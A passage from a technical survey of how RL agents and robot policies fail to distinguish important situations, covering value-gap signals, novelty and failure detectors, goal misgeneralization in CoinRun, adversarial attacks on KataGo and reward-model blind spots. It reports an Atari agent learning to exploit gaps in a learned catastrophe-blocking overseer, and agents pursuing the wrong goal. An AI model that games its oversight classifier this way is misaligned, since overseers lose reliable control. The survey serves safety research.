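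The theorem's condition matters because in some environments no policy produces a gap. Allen and colleagues expect such environments to be rare, but they constructed one. The agent sees two colours in succession, then has to turn one way if they belong to the same family, such as red and pink, and the other way if they don't. Neither colour alone predicts the reward, so both estimates are zero everywhere. Giving the agent one bit of memory with a random update rule almost always breaks the symmetry and produces a gap.

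A more common exception arises when the merged states occur in fixed proportions whatever happened before. Allen and colleagues show that such an environment is equivalent to an ordinary MDP, since nothing the agent could remember would help it. But the agent can still be failing to distinguish states that differ in important ways. In the altered version of Catcher, suppose each fruit in the right half is bad with the same probability, and good and bad fruits fall alike. Averaging over the two types one step at a time then gives the same total as averaging over whole episodes, so the gap is zero for every policy, even though the agent keeps incurring penalties of 100.

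The λ-discrepancy can therefore detect a distinction that the agent observed earlier and failed to retain, like the colour in the T-maze, but not one that was never in the agent's observations and that nothing in them predicts. The same applies to embeddings. If an encoder dropped the colour of the traffic light from every frame, the sequence of embeddings might contain no information about it, in which case the two estimates would agree.

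The signal also misses any harm that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose both exits of the T-maze give a reward of 1, but after a red start someone is standing behind the upper exit. An overseer would reject taking that exit after a red start. Both methods correctly predict a return of 1 from every square, so there is no gap. Similarly, a car rewarded only for progress could block ambulances without producing a gap.

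In their larger experiments, Allen and colleagues used the gap to train agents with memory. A recurrent network summarized the past, two value networks with different settings of λ took this summary as input, and training penalized their disagreement. The tasks were the game Battleship, a version of PacMan with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, where the agent has to remember which rocks it has already sampled. Over 30 runs, agents trained with the penalty learned faster and reached higher returns on all four tasks than recurrent agents trained without it. In the larger RockSample, the agents without the penalty learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved. The second value network alone doesn't explain the gain, because the search for the best settings never selected a version with two networks but no penalty.

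These results are good evidence that reducing the gap helps an agent build a more useful memory. They don't test whether a person could use the gap to find a particular merged state. The theory also covers only estimates that have converged. While a network is still learning, a gap may just mean one of the value estimates is poor.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar embeddings

Novelty detectors do not depend on the reward. A simple one stores the embeddings of the training data and flags a new input if its embedding is far from all of them. It uses embeddings because distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity.

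The weakness of this approach is feature collapse, in which the encoder gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same embedding as a familiar one. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two clusters of training points in a plane. An ordinary network trained to separate the clusters mapped the whole plane onto a single line. It placed a point far from both clusters in the same position as one of them, so no detector that measured distances along the line could have flagged it.

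They trace the collapse to the training objective of deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of an encoder. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data. Its objective rewards a good fit and penalizes complexity. Once the fit is as good as it can get, only the penalty can still improve:

log |K + σ²I|,

where K is a table of similarities between the embeddings of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, σ² is the level of noise and the bars denote the determinant. With two inputs whose similarity is s and a noise level of 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − s². It falls from 1.20 to 0.40 as s rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so training gains by moving the embeddings together. Policy-gradient training exerts a similar pull when it draws together states with the same best action.

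The proposed remedy is to constrain the encoder φ so that it roughly preserves distances:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖, with a and b positive.

The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the embedding. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe three ways to impose these bounds. A penalty on the network's gradients is easy to implement but makes training sensitive to the size of the penalty. Reversible networks guarantee the bounds but use much more memory. The third way, which they chose, needs fewer computing resources. It combines residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, with spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input.

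They tested the constraint by training networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixing in pictures of house numbers. They measured AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. One method scored 0.498 without the constraint, no better than guessing, and 0.959 with it. Another method's score rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The unconstrained networks still classified about 94% of the familiar photographs correctly, so the problem couldn't be detected from their accuracy. The constrained and unconstrained networks also had different architectures, which may explain some of the improvement.

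House numbers and photographs of animals differ in almost every pixel. The lower bound is much weaker for small differences because it is proportional to the distance between the inputs. A distance-preserving encoder might still produce a negligible difference between the embeddings of two states that differ only in something as small as the ball in Pong.

A more basic limitation is that blind spots can occur in familiar inputs. The agent in the T-maze passes the junction in every episode, and the Catcher agent meets the observation [6, 8, 5] constantly in the simulator. Even a perfect novelty detector would not flag these inputs, because they are as familiar as any the agent has. A novelty detector can detect a blind spot only if the dangerous situation is new and the encoder preserves what is new about it.

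It also raises false alarms in new but harmless situations. This is a problem for general-purpose robots, which constantly meet new scenes and instructions. *VLAConf* (2026) describes how easily a detector can mistake these for anomalies.

### A classifier trained on human interventions

Failure predictors learn from labels of what went wrong, so they are the closest successors of the blind-spot maps that Ramakrishnan and colleagues built from pooled verdicts on hand-written features. One early predictor worked from pixels and came a year before the first of those maps. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn an Atari game for about four and a half hours and block every action that would have caused a "catastrophe". They then trained a convolutional network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions, and it took over the blocking for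 the rest of training.

In Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the Blocker reduced deaths per frame from 0.005 to 0.0001. A person could avert all these catastrophes at the last moment.

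An earlier version of the Blocker failed in Road Runner, where the agent could earn more points by dying at the right time and repeating the first level. After 16 million frames, the agent learned that it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it and the Blocker wouldn't react. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. The Blocker's original mistakes had gone largely unnoticed until the agent could earn more points by exploiting them. A failure predictor that looks reliable on recorded data may do worse once an agent is learning against it.

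The labels were also expensive. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). After the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number of examples would have taken about 110 days. Demonstrations in Catcher also had too few dangerous examples.

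The Blocker had one advantage over a detector that reads the agent's embedding. It received colour images of 105 by 80 pixels, while the Pong agent received grey images of 42 by 42, so the Blocker could detect distinctions that the agent's input or encoder had lost. But it could not identify them as lost. Saunders and colleagues found that the Pong Blocker worked equally well on other agents, including one trained to seek catastrophes. It had learned which actions were dangerous in the game, but not why a particular agent chose them.

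### Predicting robot failures from internal features

Most recent work on failure predictors concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and are usually built on a vision-language model (VLM). *SAFE* (2025) introduced a predictor that uses a VLA's last-layer features to score how likely the robot is to fail at each step of a task. Its training data were complete attempts at a task (rollouts), each labeled only as a success or a failure. The predictor treats every step of a failed rollout as a sign of failure, even if the robot did nothing wrong until the end. These labels take much less effort to collect than an overseer's verdict on each action, but they are less informative.

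The tests covered three VLAs. On a real robot, *SAFE* used 13 tasks with 30 successful and 30 failed attempts each, and kept three tasks out of training to test whether the predictor worked on new tasks. The simulations also held out tasks for this purpose. The table gives the average AUROC in simulation, where 0.5 is again chance.

| Detector | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
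| Failure predictor, small feed-forward network | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Failure predictor, recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance to nearest stored embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| LogpZO, a learned novelty detector | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| RND, a learned novelty detector | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The predictors did best on unseen tasks, although the margin is small and another method did slightly better in some of the simulations. The researchers fitted each novelty detector twice, once to successful attempts and once to failed ones, and used the difference as the score. The distance method also compared each embedding with stored successes and failures. All five methods therefore had failure labels, so this was not a test of ordinary novelty detection. The results mainly show that a trained classifier uses those labels better on new tasks than a distance does.

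*SAFE* also reports that embeddings from failing attempts at different tasks fall into one "failure zone". An encoder's training does not obviously require this. But in the paper's example, the embeddings enter the zone when the robot drops a pot, so the zone may reflect trouble that has already happened. The AUROC has the same problem because it uses the highest score over the whole attempt. A detector could do well by recognizing that a robot is stuck, which is much easier than recognizing that it is about to make a mistake.

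In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured how well a robot's failures can be predicted while it can still recover. They ran the vision-language-action model OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated tasks and trained simple classifiers on its internal activations to predict failure. The AUROC was about 0.8 over all steps of the held-out attempts. To find the point after which the robot almost never recovered, they restored saved simulator states and let the robot continue several times from each. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79). The next table shows what this means for an operator.

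| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

Even these figures may overstate what the classifier detects within an attempt. OpenVLA put both moka pots on the stove in only 12% of attempts but put the book in the caddy in 80%, so a classifier that only recognized the task would predict failure better than chance.

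Other results from 2026 also show that a probe can score well without being a usable alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the robot's view and trained a linear probe to find the steps just before a failure. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 within failed attempts, but only 0.689 when the camera shook instead. It also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed attempt. They do not claim to have predicted failures in independent attempts, because their training and test data shared tasks and starting positions.

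*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) found that predictors of the *SAFE* type become unreliable when objects, lighting or instructions differ from those in the training data. Adding attempts with extra objects in the scene and reworded instructions improved detection in simulation and on real robots. With one real robot policy, however, the average F1 rose only from 0.41 to 0.54, while always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. Always predicting failure gets a high F1 when failures are common, but a predictor that scores well below that baseline is missing many failures.

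The most direct test of early warning on unseen tasks comes from Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They released 3,180 simulated attempts in which Gemini, Google's multimodal model, marked the time and type of each failure from video. From each failed attempt, they train their predictor only on the steps before the failure, reasoning that later steps would teach it to recognize failures that have already happened.

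An alarm counts only if it comes no later than the failure. The score is the average share of failures detected as the false-alarm rate rises from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that raised alarms at random at the start of an attempt would score 20. Each cell shows the score on familiar tasks, then on unseen ones.

| Detector | Ten household tasks | A skill absent from training | Real robot |
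|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 85.7, then 40.2 | 71.2, then 15.9 | 43.0, then 19.6 |
| *SAFE*, recurrent network | 75.5, then 34.9 | 62.5, then 30.1 | 44.5, then 25.1 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | 75.1, then 47.9 | 67.8, then 39.0 | 47.6, then 25.8 |

The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the embeddings spread in each direction, performs very well on familiar simulated tasks but no better than chance on a new skill. The trained predictors' performance drops less, and training on the steps before a failure seems to help. But on the real robot, both are only slightly above chance on unseen tasks, and the difference between them is far smaller than the variation between test splits.

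Guarantees about false alarms weaken in the same way. *SAFE* sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past successes to keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. The guarantee depends on new attempts resembling the old ones. When Podolinsky and colleagues applied this kind of calibration to unseen tasks, the false-alarm rate stayed within the limit in at most 21% of runs. Their own method also sets a minimum for early detection, and it sets no threshold when it cannot support both targets. In the runs where it did set one, it kept false alarms within the limit 40 to 86% of the time.

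Some developers avoid failure labels because labelled failures may not cover the conditions a robot will meet. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) raises this concern. Its detector makes small changes to the policy's weights and measures how much the resulting actions differ. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines checks for unusual last-layer features and for inconsistency between successive plans. A robot that confidently and consistently does the wrong thing in a familiar-looking situation would be hard to catch with either method. *VLA-Scope* (2026) gives a failure predictor a rating of how unfamiliar the starting scene and instruction are.

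### Which failures come from the representation

None of these predictors separates blind spots from other failures. The label "failed" covers a robot that grips a can too high, one that runs out of time and one that cannot tell two cans apart. A predictor trained on such labels learns whatever these cases have in common.

Podolinsky and colleagues come closer, because their predictor also chooses among ten types of failure. In their largest simulated data set, the robot acted on the wrong object in 37% of failures and took the right object to the wrong place in another 12%. On the real robot, 57% of failures were failed grasps and only 1% involved the wrong object. A robot could pick up the wrong object because its encoder merges the two objects, because its policy head ignores a difference that the embedding preserves, or because it misread the instruction. Gemini labeled the failures from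 video, where these causes look alike.

Rogers and colleagues looked for causes inside the network by breaking its activations into 2,048 features, few of which are active at once. Of the 30 attempts that activated one of these features most strongly, 29 failed, and the robot tended to stop moving near its target. This describes the symptom in more detail but shows only an association, because the researchers did not change the feature to see whether the robot's behaviour changed.

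The "phantom grasp" in *Tri-Info* (2026) is the type of failure that most resembles a blind spot. The robot misses an object and carries on as if it were holding it, treating an empty gripper like a full one when it should try again. *Tri-Info* detects this from a weaker statistical link between the robot's actions and the changes in its state. It doesn't examine the embedding, so it cannot show whether the encoder lost the difference between a full and an empty gripper or the policy head failed to use it.

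A failure predictor that reads the embedding could help show whether the embedding lacks a distinction or the policy head fails to use it. *SAFE* shows two unseen tasks in which the robot missed its grasp, went on to the placing movement and triggered an alarm. Equal embeddings must produce equal scores, so the embeddings in these attempts must have differed from those in successful ones. This suggests that the policy head failed to use a distinction, but the predictor may have reacted to something other than the empty gripper, such as an odd arm position. A stronger test would compare full and empty grippers at the same stage of the same task, with the arm in the same position. If the predictor consistently scored them differently while the robot moved the same way in both cases, the policy head would be at fault.

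As with any probe, the absence of an alarm from the predictor is weaker evidence than an alarm. If a second predictor, trained on the camera images with the same labels, raised an alarm where the first one didn't, the encoder would be the likely cause. Podolinsky and colleagues gave all their embedding-based detectors the same vector, so their comparison shows which detector uses that vector best, but not what the vector leaves out.

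## Behavioural tests: changing the situation and watching the action

In a behavioural test, the tester changes something that should alter the agent's action, or searches for situations that the agent mishandles, and watches what the agent does. This requires no access to the agent's embedding. Comparing actions on matched inputs is the most direct way to establish a blind spot. But the same wrong action can have several causes, each of which needs a different repair.

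### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents from pixels on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization because the agents remained competent but pursued something other than the reward.

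An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it when it is in the agent's path, so the test needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than this baseline predicted, so the coin may have had some effect. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that shares the game's name, found a similarly small difference. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the 59% figure would seem to show that the agent usually pursues the coin.

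Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents learned to reach coins anywhere in the level if the training coins were spread over its rightmost 20%. Mazes required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The mouse kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

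In one further test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall, and it did so all 114 times it reached the wall. Another test examined the "critic", which PPO trains alongside the policy to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, so the critic's estimates would have been a poor guide to the policy's behaviour.

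In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When Langosco and colleagues then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its choice depended on colour, so its embedding must have encoded colour. We don't know whether the embedding also encoded shape, since an agent can encode shape and still choose by colour.

To distinguish a wrong goal from plain confusion, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of the agent's path τ:

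p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The first probability averages over rewards R that the agent might be pursuing, and the second averages over fixed rules d for choosing actions. The weights η are prior probabilities. If the agent earns little reward but the first probability is higher, it counts as pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid, a path to the goal's old location had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the reward explanation and 30 under the fixed-rule explanation, where lower means more probable. For an agent that got stuck, the values were 72 and 69. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. It also uses only the path, so it cannot show whether the encoder recorded the coin.

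The same approach works for older games, and *HackAtari* (2024) offers Atari environments for research on robustness. In Pong, for example, if the opponent's paddle follows the ball closely, an agent can position its own paddle by watching either one. Holding the opponent still while the ball moves normally would show which cue the agent uses. The tester would also need a control, such as changing the opponent's colour but not its movement, because any unfamiliar picture might disrupt the agent.

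### Why the agent ignores the coin

In CoinRun, the coin is visible in the pixels, so the failure does not come from the sensor. The encoder may have discarded the coin, since the wall indicated the same place in training. The policy head may receive the coin's position but give it too little weight. The agent may also have learned the goal of going right, in which case it could represent the coin perfectly without using it to choose actions.

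A learned goal consists in how the network uses its information and is not a separate component, so a coin that the agent ignores because of its goal is still an unused distinction. The evidence for a learned goal is that the agent behaves consistently across many changes, as it did when it walked through the wall. The next table shows the results to expect from four follow-up measurements if only one cause is present.

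| Cause | Classifier on raw images | Probe on the embedding | New policy head, same encoder | Exaggerating the coin in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor misses the coin | Fails | Fails | Fails | No difference to exaggerate |
| Encoder loses the coin | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Little or no difference to exaggerate |
| Head gives it too little weight | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Changes the action |
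| Agent has learned to go right | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | May change nothing |

The causes can occur together. For example, once an agent has learned to go right, training does little to make its encoder keep recording the coin.

The developer can freeze the encoder and train only a new head on levels where the coin moves. If the new agent pursues the coin, the old embedding contained the information needed to do so. The experiment with 2% of levels doesn't show whether the old embedding was sufficient, because those agents trained entirely on the mixed levels and their encoders may have changed too.

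Editing tests whether the existing head responds to a difference. Let z be the embedding of a scene without the coin and z′ the embedding of the same scene with it. The tester gives the policy head

z + α(z′ − z)

and increases α. At α = 1 the result is z′, so the head does exactly what it does in the real scene with the coin, and the edit only repeats the behavioural test. Larger values are more informative. In the earlier example of a van and an ambulance, driving on won by a margin of 2 and the ambulance moved that margin by 0.5. If the difference favours pulling over, α = 5 moves the margin by 2.5 and the car pulls over. If the head gave this difference no weight, no value of α would change the action.

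A large edit can also produce an embedding unlike any from a real scene, and large enough edits in many directions will change the action. The tester should therefore compare the chosen edit with random edits of the same size and check that the agent's other behaviour remains intact. Langosco and colleagues compared the agent's outputs, not its embeddings, so their results don't show whether the encoder discarded information about the coin.

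### Searching for KataGo's weaknesses

The experimenters had to suspect that the coin's position mattered before they would think to move it, but an adversarial search can find weaknesses that nobody suspects. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a network to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures an opponent's connected group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the size of the search is measured in "visits" per move. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights.

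The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After Wang and colleagues blocked this with a simple rule, a second adversary found a better attack. It got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured the group. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary played like a novice and lost to a team member who was new to Go. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The attack therefore didn't depend on superior play or on one exact sequence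 of moves.

### What KataGo fails to distinguish

Wang and colleagues also constructed matched positions. For example, changing the colour of one stone could break a ring but leave the score, the status of every group and the best next move almost unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The network evidently distinguishes a ring from a broken ring, even where the difference should not matter, but it seems not to distinguish a safe ring from one in danger.

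Wang and colleagues then compared the network's activations on the matched boards. Two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 differed across the whole board, and there was no comparable pattern in earlier layers. When the ring was already broken and the changed stone was irrelevant, activations in these channels were normal. Later versions of KataGo that had trained on ring positions differed from the original in the same channels. This is good evidence that the channels are connected with the mistake, but Wang and colleagues did not alter them to see whether KataGo's evaluation changed. They suggest that the cause may lie in an earlier layer.

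David Wu, KataGo's developer, hypothesizes that information about liberties travels around the ring without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. KataGo's input shows every stone and includes liberty counts computed by ordinary code, so missing input cannot explain the failure.

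A correct move is weak evidence that an agent has recognized the danger. At an earlier stage of the attack, which targeted large groups of various shapes, an old version of KataGo survived more often than its stronger successors. The expert's analysis suggests that this version made many defensive moves when it was far ahead, some of which happened to save the group. If an overseer would accept such a move in both safe and dangerous positions, failing to make it is a policy error rather than a blind spot under the revised definition.

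### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions containing rings of stones. Wang and colleagues' original adversary then won only 5.9% of its games against a May 2023 network playing without search. After further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo using 4,096 visits of search per move, still by capturing rings.

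Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's continued training on ring positions. The second trained KataGo against a series of adversaries over nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New or retrained adversaries beat all three, as the table shows.

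| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search did make the attacks less successful. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but just 4% at 4,096. The two defences that trained on attacks also worked well against those attacks, and the transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original ring adversary at 512 visits. Testing with an old attack would therefore have made these programs look much safer than they were. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings,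 winning 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by inducing it to give away two stones.

The transformer had the same weakness as the convolutional networks, and it misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards. This counts against Wu's suggestion that the weakness might arise because a convolutional network learns a local rule for judging groups that doesn't extend to large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program rarely meets an opponent that builds such positions. The two kinds of network could still fail for different reasons.

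Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. Win rates cannot establish this, and the activations that Wang and colleagues measured suggest that at least one version of KataGo does represent whether a ring is complete. Probing for whether the ring is in danger would better test what information the network has lost.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, came closer to such a test. They trained two ten-block networks, one purely convolutional and one that also contained transformer blocks, on a million human games. The original ring adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the mixed one in 23.91%. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that a new adversary might win much more often.

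Ju and colleagues then froze both networks and trained a new output head on each to predict the result of a "ladder", a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board. The head was right for 59.15% of ladders with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the mixed one. Half the ladders ended in escape, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. A new head could therefore extract much more information about ladders from the mixed network.

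For rings, they used a head that predicts who will own each point, with outputs from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. If this is an average over points whose true values are −1 or 1, always answering 0 would give an error of 1, so the convolutional network was often confidently wrong and the mixed one did slightly worse than always answering 0. These errors are consistent with a failure in the encoder, but a head can also make wrong predictions when its input contains the right information.

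### Recovering the right move in a chess network

Reading and editing a network's activations can show that it computed the right answer but did not output it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied the policy network of the chess program Leela, and adapted the logit lens to read a choice of move from the activations at each layer. In some puzzles, the middle layers gave the correct move but the final output did not. The network's ability to look ahead appeared normal in these positions.

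The researchers then changed the activations to weaken the influence of safety-related concepts, and the network chose the correct move in most of these puzzles. This is causal evidence that later processing had overridden a solution the network had already found. A tester who saw only the final move might conclude that the network couldn't solve the puzzle.

The training objective did not cause the failure either, because the network's training target would have put almost all its weight on the solution. The more selective the edits are, the more strongly the result supports a specific cause. If the edits also spoiled many good moves in ordinary positions, they might have made the network more prone to reckless moves in general.

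### Robot policies in altered scenes

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) can fail when the picture, the instruction or the robot's position changes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies all three in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot tasks. The next table gives average success rates, in percent, for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, a version fine-tuned with a different method.

| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
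|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8 | 56.4 |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5 | 31.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 |
| Sensor noise | 15.2 | 75.8 |
| Object layout | 28.5 | 74.2 |
| All changes | 15.6 | 69.6 |

In many of these failures, the robot reacts to a difference it should ignore, which is the reverse of a blind spot. A new background or different lighting, for example, shouldn't change what it does. A new starting position or layout does require different movements, and a robot that repeats the ones it learned for the old arrangement is ignoring a difference that matters. The success rate alone doesn't show whether a robot failed for this reason or another.

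A high score on changed instructions is also ambiguous, because the robot may understand the new wording or may ignore the instruction and infer the task from the scene. OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on these changes in the suite where the objects vary, but 53.2% in the suite where several goals share the same scene. The scene doesn't reveal the task in the second suite. The gap therefore suggests that the policy relied partly on the scene, although the rewordings in that suite may also have been harder.

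*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that reported scores above 90% largely reflect memorized mappings rather than an understanding of the instructions. A clear test of this would keep the scene fixed and ask for a different task. If the robot still carried out the old task, its action would not depend on which of the two instructions it received. A probe or a retrained head could then show whether its embedding still distinguished the two instructions.

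Policies have improved quickly since those tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its model, which combines a policy with a world model, scored 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% over all the changes in *LIBERO-Plus*. It scored 96.2% with changed starting positions and 91.2% with changed instructions. The paper says its method does not by itself solve shifts in viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects.

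A category such as "camera" also doesn't identify a common cause. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested a new method against a baseline on the same 1,506 altered tasks, using two pretrained models, Ovis-U1 and Wan. With Ovis-U1, 71 camera tasks succeeded only under the new method and 9 only under the baseline. With Wan, the counts were 31 and 28. For changes to the robot's position, Wan improved instead, with 45 tasks gained and 10 lost. Each policy had only one attempt per task, so some of these differences are due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a split as uneven as 71 to 9.

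Comparisons between policies also need to account for how well each policy does on the original tasks. A policy that fails in the ordinary scene will fail in many altered ones too, whatever the change. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) therefore measures how much each policy's performance changes from its performance on the unaltered tasks.

### Damage during fine-tuning

Some of these failures may begin when developers fine-tune a vision-language model on demonstrations to turn it into a robot policy. The demonstrations usually cover far fewer situations than the images and text the model originally learned from. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) argues that the model's internal features may drift away from its general visual knowledge during fine-tuning. The policy can lose a feature that doesn't help predict the demonstrated movements without performing any worse in training. If all the demonstrations use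 a red cup, for example, it can lose the difference between red and blue cups.

The paper's remedy is an extra training objective that keeps the policy's visual features aligned with those of a fixed reference encoder, so they drift less as the policy learns new movements. This can help preserve only distinctions that the reference itself represents. If the reference gives a full and an empty gripper nearly the same features, aligning the policy with it might even make the two harder for the policy to tell apart.

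A developer can check whether fine-tuning has damaged a distinction by training the same kind of probe on the model before and after fine-tuning, using the same images. A large drop in the probe's score would suggest that the distinction was lost or became harder for the probe to detect. If the score stays about the same but the robot still treats the two cases alike, the policy still encodes the distinction but doesn't use it.

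## Whether the definition carries over to learned reward models

In most of the experiments so far, a game's program supplied the reward. Many tasks have no such program because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a careful movement, so developers use a reward model learned from human judgements. A reward model also consists of an encoder and a head, so it can fail to distinguish two situations in much the same way as an agent, but the consequences and the signs of failure are different.

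### Fitting scores to human choices

The usual training data are comparisons. A person looks at two outcomes, such as two answers to the same question or two clips of a robot, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each outcome x a score r(x), and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

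If the two scores are equal, the reward model predicts that people choose x half the time. If x's score is higher by 1, it predicts that they choose x 73% of the time, and if x's score is higher by 2.94, 95% of the time. Training minimizes the average of −ln P over people's choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, then trains the agent to produce outcomes with high scores.

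A reward model takes no actions, so the definition of a blind spot has to change. Two outcomes are a blind spot in a reward model when overseers who know the relevant facts consistently rank one above the other, but the model gives them nearly the same score. "Nearly" is easier to define for scores than for distances between embeddings, because a difference in scores predicts how often one outcome will be preferred to the other. For example, a gap of 0.2 predicts that the higher-scoring outcome will be preferred 55% of the time.

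Pairs of outcomes are enough for this definition. An agent can safely merge two states that share an acceptable action, but a reward model is always wrong to give equal scores to two outcomes that people rank differently. The outcomes must still be matched, because a tie can also come from an ordinary error in weighting. For example, a model that registers both manners and correctness may score a rude correct answer the same as a polite wrong one because it gives manners too much weight.

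Suppose two answers about a medicine differ only in the dose, and people who check the dose prefer the right one 95% of the time. If the encoder gives both answers the same embedding, any head gives them the same score, and the model can only predict 50%. Its average loss on such comparisons, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is

−0.95 ln 0.5 − 0.05 ln 0.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

A model that predicted 95% would have a loss of

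−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.199.

Neither a deeper head nor more comparisons can lower the first figure. The difference is obvious in a test set made up of such pairs, but it raises the average loss by just 0.0005 if one comparison in 1,000 concerns the dose.

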